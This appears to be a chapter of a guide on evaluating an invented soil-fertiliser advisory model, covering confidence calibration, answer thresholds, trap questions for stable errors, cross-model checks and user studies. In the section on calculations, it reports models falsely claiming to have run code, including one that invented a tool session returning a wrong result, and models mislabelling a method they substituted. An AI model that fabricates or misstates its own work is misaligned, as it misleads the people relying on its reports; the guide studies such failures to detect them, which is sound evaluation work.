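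Finally, a program can rate how certain the wording sounds. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used one that scores each sentence from 1 to 6. Unless the service's software displays a number, wording is the only sign of confidence that advisers see. The wording can mislead them, because a firm sentence may describe an uncertain finding. For example, "Only about one application in four pays back at 'optimum'" states firmly that the benefit is uncertain.

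Models are not very good at judging how certain the science is. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) took 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, hid the confidence labels that climate scientists had given them, and asked models to choose the correct label from four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for non-experts. Most models overstated the scientists' confidence, and longer reasoning made this worse. With web search, Gemini reached 89.3%, perhaps partly because it could find the labelled statements themselves.

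Some providers return a number called "confidence" without explaining it. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, worked out that one commercial model's number was the top option's probability, rescaled so that a blind guess scored 0. When a model splits its probability evenly between two of four options, this number is (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33, not 0.50. Anyone who read it as the chance of being right would have thought the model much less well calibrated than it was.

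### Measuring confidence on the 200 answers

Suppose that in its main test, the service asks the soil model to give a percentage with each answer, and the model uses only four different values.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Right if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 140 | 130 | 92.9% | 133 |
| 85% | 30 | 26 | 86.7% | 25.5 |
| 70% | 20 | 16 | 80.0% | 14 |
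| 50% | 10 | 8 | 80.0% | 5 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each band weighted by its number of answers:

calibration error = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |share right − confidence|.

Here the gaps amount to 3, 0.5, 2 and 3 answers, so the calibration error is 8.5 / 200 = 0.04. A perfect score would be 0. The result depends partly on how the evaluator forms the bands, and small bands add error by chance. With a model perfectly calibrated at 50%, a band of ten answers would still miss by 12 percentage points on average.

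Half of the model's 20 errors are in the top band, even though its calibration error is only 0.04. If the advisers looked up every answer with confidence below 95%, they would still miss ten errors. The error rate in the top band is 10 / 140 = 7.1%, with a Wilson interval of 4% to 13%, so the model does not meet the third criterion. The true rate could still be below 5%, but the service would need a larger test to show it.

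Better calibration alone would not have been enough either, because a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and the criterion allows fewer errors than that. To pass, the model has to give its highest confidence only to answers that are almost always right.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, a right answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so confident errors raise the score sharply. The four bands add 9.35, 3.48, 3.40 and 2.50, which gives a score of 18.73 / 200 = 0.094.

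If the model had stated 90% for every answer, its Brier score would have been slightly better, at 0.090, and its calibration error would have been zero. But advisers could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. Evaluators should therefore always report calibration error with a table or plot of the bands.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Since AUC depends only on the order of the confidence values, a model can score well even if those values are all too high.

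For someone deciding how to use a model, the most practical measure is its error rate when it answers only a given share of the questions. The evaluator withholds the least confident answers and counts the errors among the rest.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Answering rate | Errors among the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 20 of 200 (10.0%) |
| 70% | 95% | 18 of 190 (9.5%) |
| 85% | 85% | 14 of 170 (8.2%) |
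| 95% | 70% | 10 of 140 (7.1%) |

Withholding 60 answers removes 10 wrong answers but also 50 right ones, so the soil model's stated confidence is a weak guide to which answers are wrong.

### How the sources compare on long scientific answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these approaches on 685,000 replies from up to 20 models. The questions covered science and mathematics, from school arithmetic to graduate-level problems, and average reply length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest set to 2,403 on the hardest. The team generated each reply once and applied every method to the same replies, so variation in the answers could not explain differences between the methods.

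Of the confidence measures tested, only agreement among ten repeated answers was well calibrated. When asked for a percentage, most models gave the same few high values whether or not the answer was right, though the GPT-OSS models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. The verdict method usually gave values close to 100%. Another method checked whether alternative tokens would have changed the meaning, then multiplied token probabilities. It gave values near zero for almost every long answer.

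The answer to every question was a fixed option or a number. For multiple choice, the model judged each option separately in several sentences, and the team grouped the replies by whether they accepted the option. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that grouping is harder for open-ended advice. If an adviser's question leaves out the laboratory method, ten replies may differ because each assumes a different one. Low agreement is useful here because it shows a problem with the question. Checking agreement also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

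*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025), however, found that agreement overstated the accuracy of both models tested on general-knowledge and mathematics questions. An evaluator should therefore check agreement against graded answers, like any other confidence value.

The verdict method may also work better than it appeared to in the benchmark. Xie and colleagues tested it on mathematics and trivia questions, where five models had AUCs between 0.69 and 0.86. The models' confidence was often far too high or too low, but it tended to be higher for right answers. These questions needed shorter answers than the hardest ones in the benchmark by Müller and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. An evaluator can rescale confidence values that are at least partly in the right order, but rescaling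 cannot help if nearly all of them are 99%.

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models the same answers to general-knowledge questions, either as the model's own reply or as a suggestion from the user. Average confidence was higher for the "own" answers, by 16 percentage points with the verdict method, 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with the verbal scale. Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration. The advisory service can present answers this way by pasting each reply into a new conversation and asking how likely the reply is to be right.

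### Confidence in predictions of experiments

Predicting the result of a new experiment is a harder test, because the model cannot recall the answer. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 such tasks, drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Each model received a description of the experiment and had to predict the outcome without web search. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all older than the strongest models of December 2026.

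The models predicted between 14% and 26% of the outcomes correctly, and human experts about 20%. The models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence tracked accuracy no better. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least feasible to predict to about 80% on those they rated most feasible.

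The models were also more accurate on the tasks that the experts had judged feasible, so the tasks differed in a way that the models' own ratings did not reflect. An institution could therefore have specialists decide which kinds of question a model may answer, rather than relying on the model's stated confidence. Sehwag and colleagues collected only self-reported ratings from the models and did not test agreement among repeated predictions, which might have tracked accuracy better.

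These results matter more when a user asks what a new treatment will do on an unusual soil than when an adviser asks a routine question. Most routine questions have an established answer, so the results do not apply to them directly.

### What fine-tuning does to confidence

Most conversational models have already lost some calibration before anyone specialises them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the raw and conversational versions of six models on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the answer letters to measure confidence. Training the models to follow instructions raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised calibration error by 0.13. Adding the usual chat format raised the error by almost another 0.03. For Qwen3 30B, the two steps together raised the error from 0.04 to 0.14.

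Müller and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the model families they tested, with Mistral's models as an exception. Many conversational models put almost all the probability on one answer letter, whether that answer was right or wrong. Among models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 still spread their probability over several options, while GPT-OSS and Mistral's Magistral did not. The companies do not publish enough about how they trained the models to explain the difference.

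Specialising a model changes its confidence again. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed 12 confidence scores through the fine-tuning of six models on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, a total of 216 combinations. For each combination, it measured how much the remaining answers improved when the least confident ones were withheld. A value of 1 is as good as withholding the worst answers first, and 0 is no better than withholding at random. This value fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the training data to the next, so one more pass may ruin a score that had worked well.

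The study reports that the scores became worse in 112 cases and better in 104, but this split is hard to interpret because two of the scores, average token probability and average token entropy, measure much the same thing in opposite directions. In the published results, one usually improved by almost exactly as much as the other worsened (+0.209 and −0.208 for one model on translation), which suggests that nobody reversed the entropy score before counting. Average token probability alone improved in 13 of 18 cases and worsened in five, four of them in mathematics. The changes were still large and differed from task to task, so a confidence check on the base model gives little information about the specialised one.

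One reason for such changes is that fine-tuning can raise the probability of any text that resembles the training data, true or false. In an example from the study, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the opposite answer with a confidence of 0.70.

Training a model on material it already knows seems to increase overconfidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted science questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions. On familiar questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising. On unfamiliar ones, accuracy and confidence rose together. A soil model trained on textbook facts that its base model already knew could therefore become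 more confident without becoming more accurate. Removing a quarter of the familiar questions improved calibration on one set of questions but worsened it on another, so leaving them out was not a dependable remedy.

#### Less certain inside, slightly firmer in wording

SciFactCheck, the comparison of seven specialised models with their base models, measured both the models' internal certainty and how confident their wording was. The median log-probability per token was −0.154 for the specialised models and −0.125 for the general-purpose ones, or typical token probabilities of about 86% and 88%. On the six-point scale for wording, the specialised models scored 4.869 and the general-purpose ones 4.837. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific fine-tuning teaches models to sound confident without giving them the knowledge to support it.

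Both differences are small. Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.36 for internal certainty and 0.15 for wording. An adviser would not notice a difference of 0.03 on a six-point scale.

The individual pairs also only partly support the conclusion. Internal certainty fell in four of the seven pairs and rose in the other three, and only three pairs combined lower internal certainty with firmer wording. Two conversational Llama 2 models in the general-purpose group widened the overall gap because they had very high token probabilities, but neither was the direct base of a specialised model. The result is a good reason to test whether a specialised model's tone matches its accuracy, though it is only weak evidence of a mismatch.

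### Restoring calibration

The easiest fix is to rescale the confidence values. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this with verdicts from the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B. They used 500 graded answers to fit a curve that converts each raw value into the share of answers that are right at that value. On new questions from the same collection, the Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189. The AUC stayed at 0.779 because the curve changes the values but not their order.

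Developers can also train a model to state confidence percentages that better match its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues put each training question to GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B several times and recorded how often the answers agreed. They then measured how often each model was right at each level of agreement, and trained it to state that percentage as its confidence. If answers with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the model learned to say about 60%. After training, it needed to answer a question only once to state its confidence.

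GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.41–0.75 to 0.04–0.08 on new questions from the fields used in training. Accuracy barely changed, so the improvement came from better confidence estimates. Calibration improved less, and less consistently, in other fields.

| Test outside the training fields | Calibration error before → after | AUC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
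| Legal questions | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |

On TruthfulQA, the model became better at ranking its answers but worse at stating how likely they were to be right. Steyvers and colleagues then also trained it to pick which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. This brought the calibration error to 0.15 for medicine and law and 0.13 for TruthfulQA, which is still slightly worse than before any training.

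Other methods work with the probabilities a model assigns to its answers instead of the percentage it states. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, including examples in which it had to judge its own answers, and its average calibration error on those tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Reinforcement learning and preference training on the same material made its confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to match how often each answer occurs in the data, whereas the other two methods reward it for putting more and more probability on the preferred answer.

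Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, further fine-tuned models that had already gone through preference training. This reduced calibration error from 14–20% to 2–7%, but only on multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues penalised high confidence only on questions the model already knew, which cut calibration error for Llama 3 8B by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning.

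Poor calibration is therefore a weak reason to reject a model that its owner can still train. The soil model's developers could apply the method of Steyvers and colleagues to a few thousand graded practice questions. The retrained model would need separate tests on fertiliser, lime and water questions, because good calibration in one field does not guarantee it in another.

### Setting a threshold for answering

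With a usable confidence value, the service can have the software withhold any answer below a threshold and refer the adviser to the state guide or a specialist. The right threshold depends on what errors cost. If a right answer is worth *B* and a wrong one costs *C*, answering with a probability *p* of being right is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a right answer saves the adviser $10 of time and a wrong one costs the farmer $90 on average. The threshold is then 90 / 100 = 90%. A severe error costs much more, so questions about well water should have a higher threshold than questions about the terms in a laboratory report. The formula assumes *p* is calibrated. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 75% of the time, the service will release many answers it should have withheld.

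No confidence threshold would let the current soil model meet the third criterion. The model never states a confidence above 95%, and 7.1% of its answers at that level are wrong. Withholding all answers below 95% would also fail the first criterion, because refusals count against the model and only 130 of the 200 answers, or 65%, would be acceptable. The service would then have to handle about 300 referrals in a week of 1,000 questions. The service needs either a confidence value that better separates right answers from wrong ones or a more accurate model.

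#### Why the threshold needs separate data

The service should choose its confidence source, rescaling and threshold during the practice rounds, as it would make any other change to the system. Suppose it instead tried all five confidence sources on the final set, and each had a true error rate of 7% among its 100 most confident answers. Each source would have a 16% chance of showing fewer than 5% errors by luck. If the results were independent, there would be a 59% chance of at least one source passing. The results are partly related because they come from the same answers, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 16%.

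#### Why it may not transfer

A threshold that works on one set of questions can fail on another. Besides rescaling the verdicts, Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to predict whether an answer was right, using 8,000 graded answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, this model released answers to 30.9% of new TriviaQA questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The rescaled verdicts released answers to only 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong.

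The team then applied the same system, unchanged, to NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The system answered only 9.5% of them, and 43.0% of those answers were wrong. At the 85% threshold, where fewer than 15% should have been wrong, the error rate was 33.8%, though that figure is based on about 20 answers in each of three training runs. Automatic marking also counted some right answers as wrong because they used unexpected words, so the true error rates are lower on both collections. Even after some of the marking was corrected by hand, the system scored no better on NQ-Open than one that never answered, under a scoring rule that penalised errors.

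Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares found similar variation in a model that returns probabilities without writing any text. When it gave an answer a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong 3.9% of the time on one set of biology questions, 7.5% on a set about computer security, and 38.1% on questions about findings in the biology literature, although the last figure represents only 8 of 21 answers. The calibration error was 0.034 across all 6,020 questions, but it reached 0.193 on one of the smaller sets. A model can therefore be well calibrated overall even if its high confidence means little on one type of question.

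The advisory service should check the error rate among answers above its confidence threshold separately for each main type of question. It cannot set a reliable threshold for each of eight topics with only 25 questions per topic, because even 140 answers leave an interval of 4% to 13% for the error rate. Two or three broad groups are more realistic, such as routine fertiliser rates, questions with missing details, and anything that affects health or drinking water. If a group has too few graded answers to set a threshold, the software can refer all questions in that group to a person. The service should repeat the check whenever the developers retrain the model, change its instructions or replace the guide it consults.

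## Finding errors that the model repeats with confidence

A confidence threshold removes a wrong answer only if the model is less confident in it than in its right answers. A model that has learned something false may be just as confident in it. Suppose the invented soil model learned Iowa's 2013 phosphorus classes, which rate a Bray P1 reading of 17 ppm as "optimum". The class for that reading changed to "low" in 2023. When an adviser asks about the reading, the model still answers "optimum" with a stated confidence of 95%. It gives the same answer in ten new conversations and confirms it when asked whether it is right. The stated confidence, the repetition and the confirmation all come from what the model has learned, so none of them can show that the class has changed.

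A stable error is a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as stable if 15 further answers all meant the same as the first. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, disagreement among repeated answers separated varying errors from right answers well (AUC 0.88), but did no better than chance for stable errors (AUC 0.46). This is unsurprising because stable errors are defined by their consistency. But other methods also did worse on stable errors, with the AUC falling from 0.82 to 0.63 for token probabilities and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a small network that uses the model's internal activity. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many stable ones.

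Training a model for conversation usually worsens its calibration and also seems to make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked raw and conversational versions of five fairly small models about 22,000 factual questions. Their counts imply that, among answers with an average token probability of at least 95%, the raw versions got 3% to 4% wrong and the conversational versions 11% to 26%. When the team asked ten more times, the conversational models repeated 68.4% of their confident errors unchanged.

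Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of confident errors in models' internal states. GPT-4.1-mini answered 532 yes-or-no factual questions, and on 21% of them it gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 80%. Okutomi then gave a sample of the questions to three open models, slightly disturbed the numbers that represent the text, and measured how far each model's internal state moved. The states moved about as much on questions that GPT-4.1-mini had confidently got wrong as on those it had confidently got right. Confident errors may therefore be no more easily disturbed than right answers, but the evidence is indirect because the three open models might have made different errors.

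Okutomi also let GPT-4.1-mini decline to answer. Confident errors fell from about 112 to 15, but right answers fell from 340 to 169, so an adviser would have lost half of the useful replies.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an audit of six leading models. The models answered 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. However, the grading program had rejected some right answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under provisional corrected scoring, the share fell to about 50%. Sánchez warns against quoting either figure without saying which scoring produced it.

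The advisory service's third criterion limits the error rate among confident answers, which neither figure measures. Under the original scoring, GPT-5.6-sol was wrong on 19% of its answers with a confidence of 90 or more, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was wrong on 11%.

### Writing trap questions

The model's own signals don't reveal stable errors, so the service has to provoke them with trap questions. In each trap question, a likely mistake leads to a wrong answer that the experts can predict.

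| Trap | Question for the soil model | Predicted wrong answer | Acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | A Mehlich-7 test shows 20 ppm phosphorus. How much phosphate for corn? | Any rate | No such test is known, so check the laboratory report |
| False premise | Since 20 ppm by Olsen is "low", how much phosphate does corn need? | 85 pounds | It is "high", so none |
| Overturned finding | Which class is 17 ppm by Bray P1 for corn? | "Optimum" | "Low", since 2023 |
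| Standard method fails | Bray P1 shows 15 ppm in soil of pH 7.8. How much phosphate for corn? | 85 pounds | Bray often reads too low at this pH, so use another test |
| Missing information | The soil test shows 20 ppm phosphorus. How much phosphate for corn? | 67 pounds | Which method did the laboratory use? |

Each trap question needs a matching ordinary question that differs from it in one detail. For the question about the invented Mehlich-7 test, the match is a question about the real Mehlich-3 test, measured by ICP. If a model gets the ordinary question wrong, it lacks the basic knowledge, so its failure on the trap question reveals little more. If it refuses to answer both, it may be cautious about everything.

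The service should ask each trap question ten times, each in a new conversation, and then reword the ones the model fails. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that rewording can correct from errors that persist through every rewording tried. An error's group can depend on how many rewordings the evaluator tries, but the distinction helps the service choose a fix. If a clearer question gets the right answer, the service can change the form that advisers fill in. Otherwise, the model probably needs a better source or more training.

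#### Invented names

In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues tested 57 models on 200 fictional bacterial species. Fifty of the names combine two English words ("Blue Apple"), 50 combine two Latin words ("Corpus magnum"), 50 pair a real genus with an invented species name ("Escherichia phantasmus"), and 50 pair an invented genus with a real species name ("Pseudobacterium coli"). The test appears on the website of Germany's Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research.

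The team asked each model to rate its knowledge of the species as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three prompts also allowed "NA" (no information). The best models answered "intermediate" or "extensive" in at most 0.5% of their replies, and the worst in about 65%. Counting "limited" as a partial error widens the range to 0.5–92%, but this is harsh on replies to the prompt without "NA", where "limited" was the lowest rating available.

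These results measure only how a model rates its own knowledge. A model could choose "limited" and still invent a convincing paragraph about the species when a user asks for one. In the soil test, evaluators should therefore ask the model for a fertiliser rate, as an adviser would. The four sets are still a good pattern to copy, because "Mehlich-7" resembles a real method much more closely than a wholly invented word does. The experts must first check that no laboratory uses the name.

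#### Familiar words with a local meaning

A question can seem complete when all its words are familiar, which makes missing information hard to notice. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) wrote questions about documents that give ordinary words a special meaning, then withheld the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly answered 44% of the questions about redefined common words, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words in their usual sense.

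The model's first answer was wrong on 229 of the 761 questions in this set. For 93 of these (41%), the model repeated the error in all ten further answers. On the redefined words, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

"Optimum" has a different meaning in soil testing than in ordinary English. In everyday use, it implies that the soil needs no more phosphorus, but Iowa's guide recommends applying enough to replace what the harvest removes. The service could ask the model, "The laboratory says phosphorus is optimum for corn. Should I apply any?" A firm "no" would show that the model used the everyday meaning.

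#### When the usual method fails

Ran and colleagues made 67 trap questions from problems in AtmosCoder-Bench by changing one condition in each so that the standard solution gave a wrong number. They calculated that number in advance so they could tell whether a model had used the standard solution or failed in another way.

In one trap problem, the solver must find the speed at which two balls rolling towards each other just miss because the Earth's rotation deflects them. The usual solution assumes that the balls meet at the midpoint, but the team had made them large enough to touch before they got there. Seven of the nine model setups gave the wrong speed that the team had predicted at least once, and this answer appeared in 18 of the 27 runs.

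Ran and colleagues counted a failure on a trap only when the model had solved the original problem, to separate this weakness from general inability. The failure rate was 36% for the weakest setup and 3% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning switched on. The 3% is probably too favourable, because GPT-5.5 had proposed 62 of the traps and the team kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it. Models did worst on traps that pushed a standard approximation outside its valid range, solving 42% of them across all setups.

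Strong models sometimes kept to the usual method even when the question ruled it out. In one problem, they had to calculate how far downwind people can smell a factory's emissions, explicitly using Turner's coefficients. Only 2 of 48 runs got the right distance. Among the replies written in prose, 23 used Briggs's coefficients instead, and 21 of those called them Turner's. Their answer was about 0.47 km instead of 0.54 km. Ran and colleagues treat this problem as an illustration and leave it out of their statistics on the hardest problems. It shows that strong models can ignore such an instruction, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

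The high-pH question in the soil table tests for the same problem. The service can add a version of the question with the warning, "Do not use the Bray scale, because the pH is 7.8." If the model still recommends 85 pounds, an adviser cannot correct the error just by adding a warning to the question.

### Calculations that the model claims to have done

Ran and colleagues looked for replies that falsely reported running a calculation by searching for claims that a computer had run something and returned a result. The search flagged 26 replies, and two experts confirmed that ten of them described invented runs. In one, ClimateGPT-70B wrote a program and then added an imaginary session in which a grading tool returned 1,500,000. When the team ran the program, it returned 0.000005, the right answer.

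Execution exposes such claims because it produces a result that the model did not write. The search still gives only a minimum count, because it covered only final replies and searched for certain phrases.

The advisory service can make the same comparison in two ways. Its software should log every use of a calculator or other tool. If the soil model writes "I ran this through the state calculator" and the log is empty, the claim is false, even if the rate is right. A program can also redo any arithmetic shown in the reply. If the model writes that 180 bushels at 0.32 pounds each remove 72 pounds of phosphate, when the product is 58, it either made an arithmetic error or did a different calculation.

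Code can run without errors even when its method is wrong. In another trap, GPT-5.5 correctly labelled a heat flux as the average over a layer of air, then used it in a formula that needs the surface value, which was twice as large. The program still ran, and only a careful reader or a comparison with the right answer could reveal the mistake.

### Checks from outside the model

Questions in daily use have no reference answers, so the service needs a source of information other than the model to catch errors that the model repeats.

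| Check | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | Mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that both models learned |
| Retrieval from current official guides | Outdated and invented facts | Facts that the search does not find or the guides do not cover |
| Recalculation | Wrong arithmetic and units | Correct arithmetic with the wrong method |
| An expert | Wrong methods and missing information | Mistakes common in the field, and answers nobody has time to read |

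#### Why a second model may agree with a wrong answer

Two models may have learned the same mistake from the same public texts. If most web pages about Iowa soils still give the 2013 classes, models from different companies will probably repeat those classes. The soil model's base model and any other model trained on the same soil papers are especially poor checkers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. It reports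 84.3% accuracy for the majority answer of 15 models and 90.5% for the best model.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The experiment does not identify the cause, and some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the reference answers.

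A correlation that high would make a second model much less useful. If two models each err on 10% of questions, independently of each other, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on

0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6%.

The second model would then be right on only four of the first model's ten errors per 100 questions, instead of nine.

This calculation may be too pessimistic for open-ended answers, because two wrong models can give different answers, which reveals a problem. Tan and colleagues found little overlap on questions without answer options. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made stable errors. But open-ended calculations can also produce matching errors. In tests by Ran and colleagues, 27 of 48 runs on a gravity problem gave the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have confirmed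 it. The overlap evidently depends on the questions, so the service has to measure it on its own questions.

#### Retrieval, recalculation and experts

Giving the model the right passage corrects many stable errors. When DeepSeek V4 Flash was given the source's definitions, its accuracy on Wu and Xiao's questions rose from 70% to 97%. When it wrote its own definitions from memory, its accuracy reached only 71%, because it corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right answers wrong. Asking the soil model to explain its terms before answering is therefore no substitute for giving it the state guide.

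Retrieval worked less well on real commercial contracts. The definitions corrected only about half of the errors, and in separate search tests, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. A search for "17 ppm phosphorus" may similarly return a page about rates and miss the table that defines the classes. The service can avoid this by always including that table in the prompt.

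For standard fertiliser rates, an ordinary program is a better check than retrieval or another model. It can take the crop, laboratory method, reading and expected harvest, look up the current class and calculate the rate. It will catch an outdated class as well as an arithmetic error, provided someone keeps its table up to date. It cannot check a reply about an unusual soil, and it must not run when the method is missing, so those questions should go to an expert.

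### Estimating how many errors a check misses

You can't tell how many errors a check missed from the number it found. To estimate how many it missed, experts have to review a random sample of the answers it passed, without seeing the check's results.

Suppose a second model checks 1,000 of the soil model's pilot answers. It flags 120, and the experts find that 60 of these are wrong. The experts then read a random sample of 200 of the 880 answers it did not flag and find six errors, or 3%. This suggests that the second model missed about 26 errors (0.03 × 880). It therefore caught about 60 of 86 errors, or 70%.

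The Wilson interval for six errors in 200 answers is 1.4% to 6.4%, which corresponds to about 12 to 56 missed errors. The check may therefore have caught anywhere from 52% to 83% of all the errors. Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. Sánchez reviewed 25 answers that the audit's grading program had passed and found nothing wrong, but notes that up to about 13% of such answers could still be wrong.

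The sample has to be random, because if the experts read only passed answers that look doubtful to them, they are likely to miss the same fluent errors that the advisers missed. They can read extra answers about well water or other high-stakes subjects, but should leave these out of the estimate.

### Reporting the errors

A single failure rate for all the traps would hide differences that matter for repair. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) classifies wrong answers as high-risk errors, unsafe answers or contradictions of the evidence, and an answer can belong to more than one class. The advisory service can report failures by both trap type and severity. Suppose it writes 20 traps of each type. In this table, each column after "Failed" counts only errors that also meet the conditions of the columns to its left.

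| Trap | Questions | Failed | Same error in all ten repeats | Stated confidence of 95% | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| False premise | 20 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Overturned finding | 20 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Standard method fails | 20 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Missing information | 20 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 29 | 24 | 16 |

The model failed 40% of the traps but gave unacceptable answers to 10% of the questions in the main test. The main test estimates the error rate in ordinary use, because it has the same mix of questions as the advisers' log. The experts wrote the traps to make the model fail, and different traps could have raised or lowered the 40%. Wu and Xiao likewise say that their error rates describe their diagnostic questions, not live requests.

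Trap results can give a rough estimate of errors in ordinary use only if the service knows how often the tested situation occurs. If 4% of the advisers' questions omit a necessary detail, and the model fails 60% of such questions, about 24 of 1,000 weekly answers will be wrong for this reason. With only 20 traps, the interval around that estimate runs from about 15 to 31 wrong answers. Real questions may also be easier or harder than the experts' versions, so grading a random sample of real incomplete questions would give a better estimate.

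The trap results should stay out of the four pass criteria, but the experts should read all 16 stable, confident and severe errors before the service decides. Thirteen come from missing details or from conditions that rule out the standard method. A form that requires the laboratory method and the soil's pH, and a program that rejects Bray readings at high pH, could together prevent most of these. The service would then need new traps to test these changes.

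## Testing the advice with its users and after release

The tests described so far stop at the model's reply. In daily use, an adviser decides what to type, reads the reply and turns it into a recommendation, and can make mistakes at each step. Kpodo (2026), in *Beyond the model*, argues that developers of farm-advice systems should therefore test whether farmers understand and trust the advice, as well as whether it is accurate.

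### How users lose correct answers

The best evidence comes from an Oxford medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios in which they had symptoms at home. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use one of three models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors had beforehand agreed on the right course of action and listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

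| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentions one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Users of all three models did much worse than this, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final responses. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

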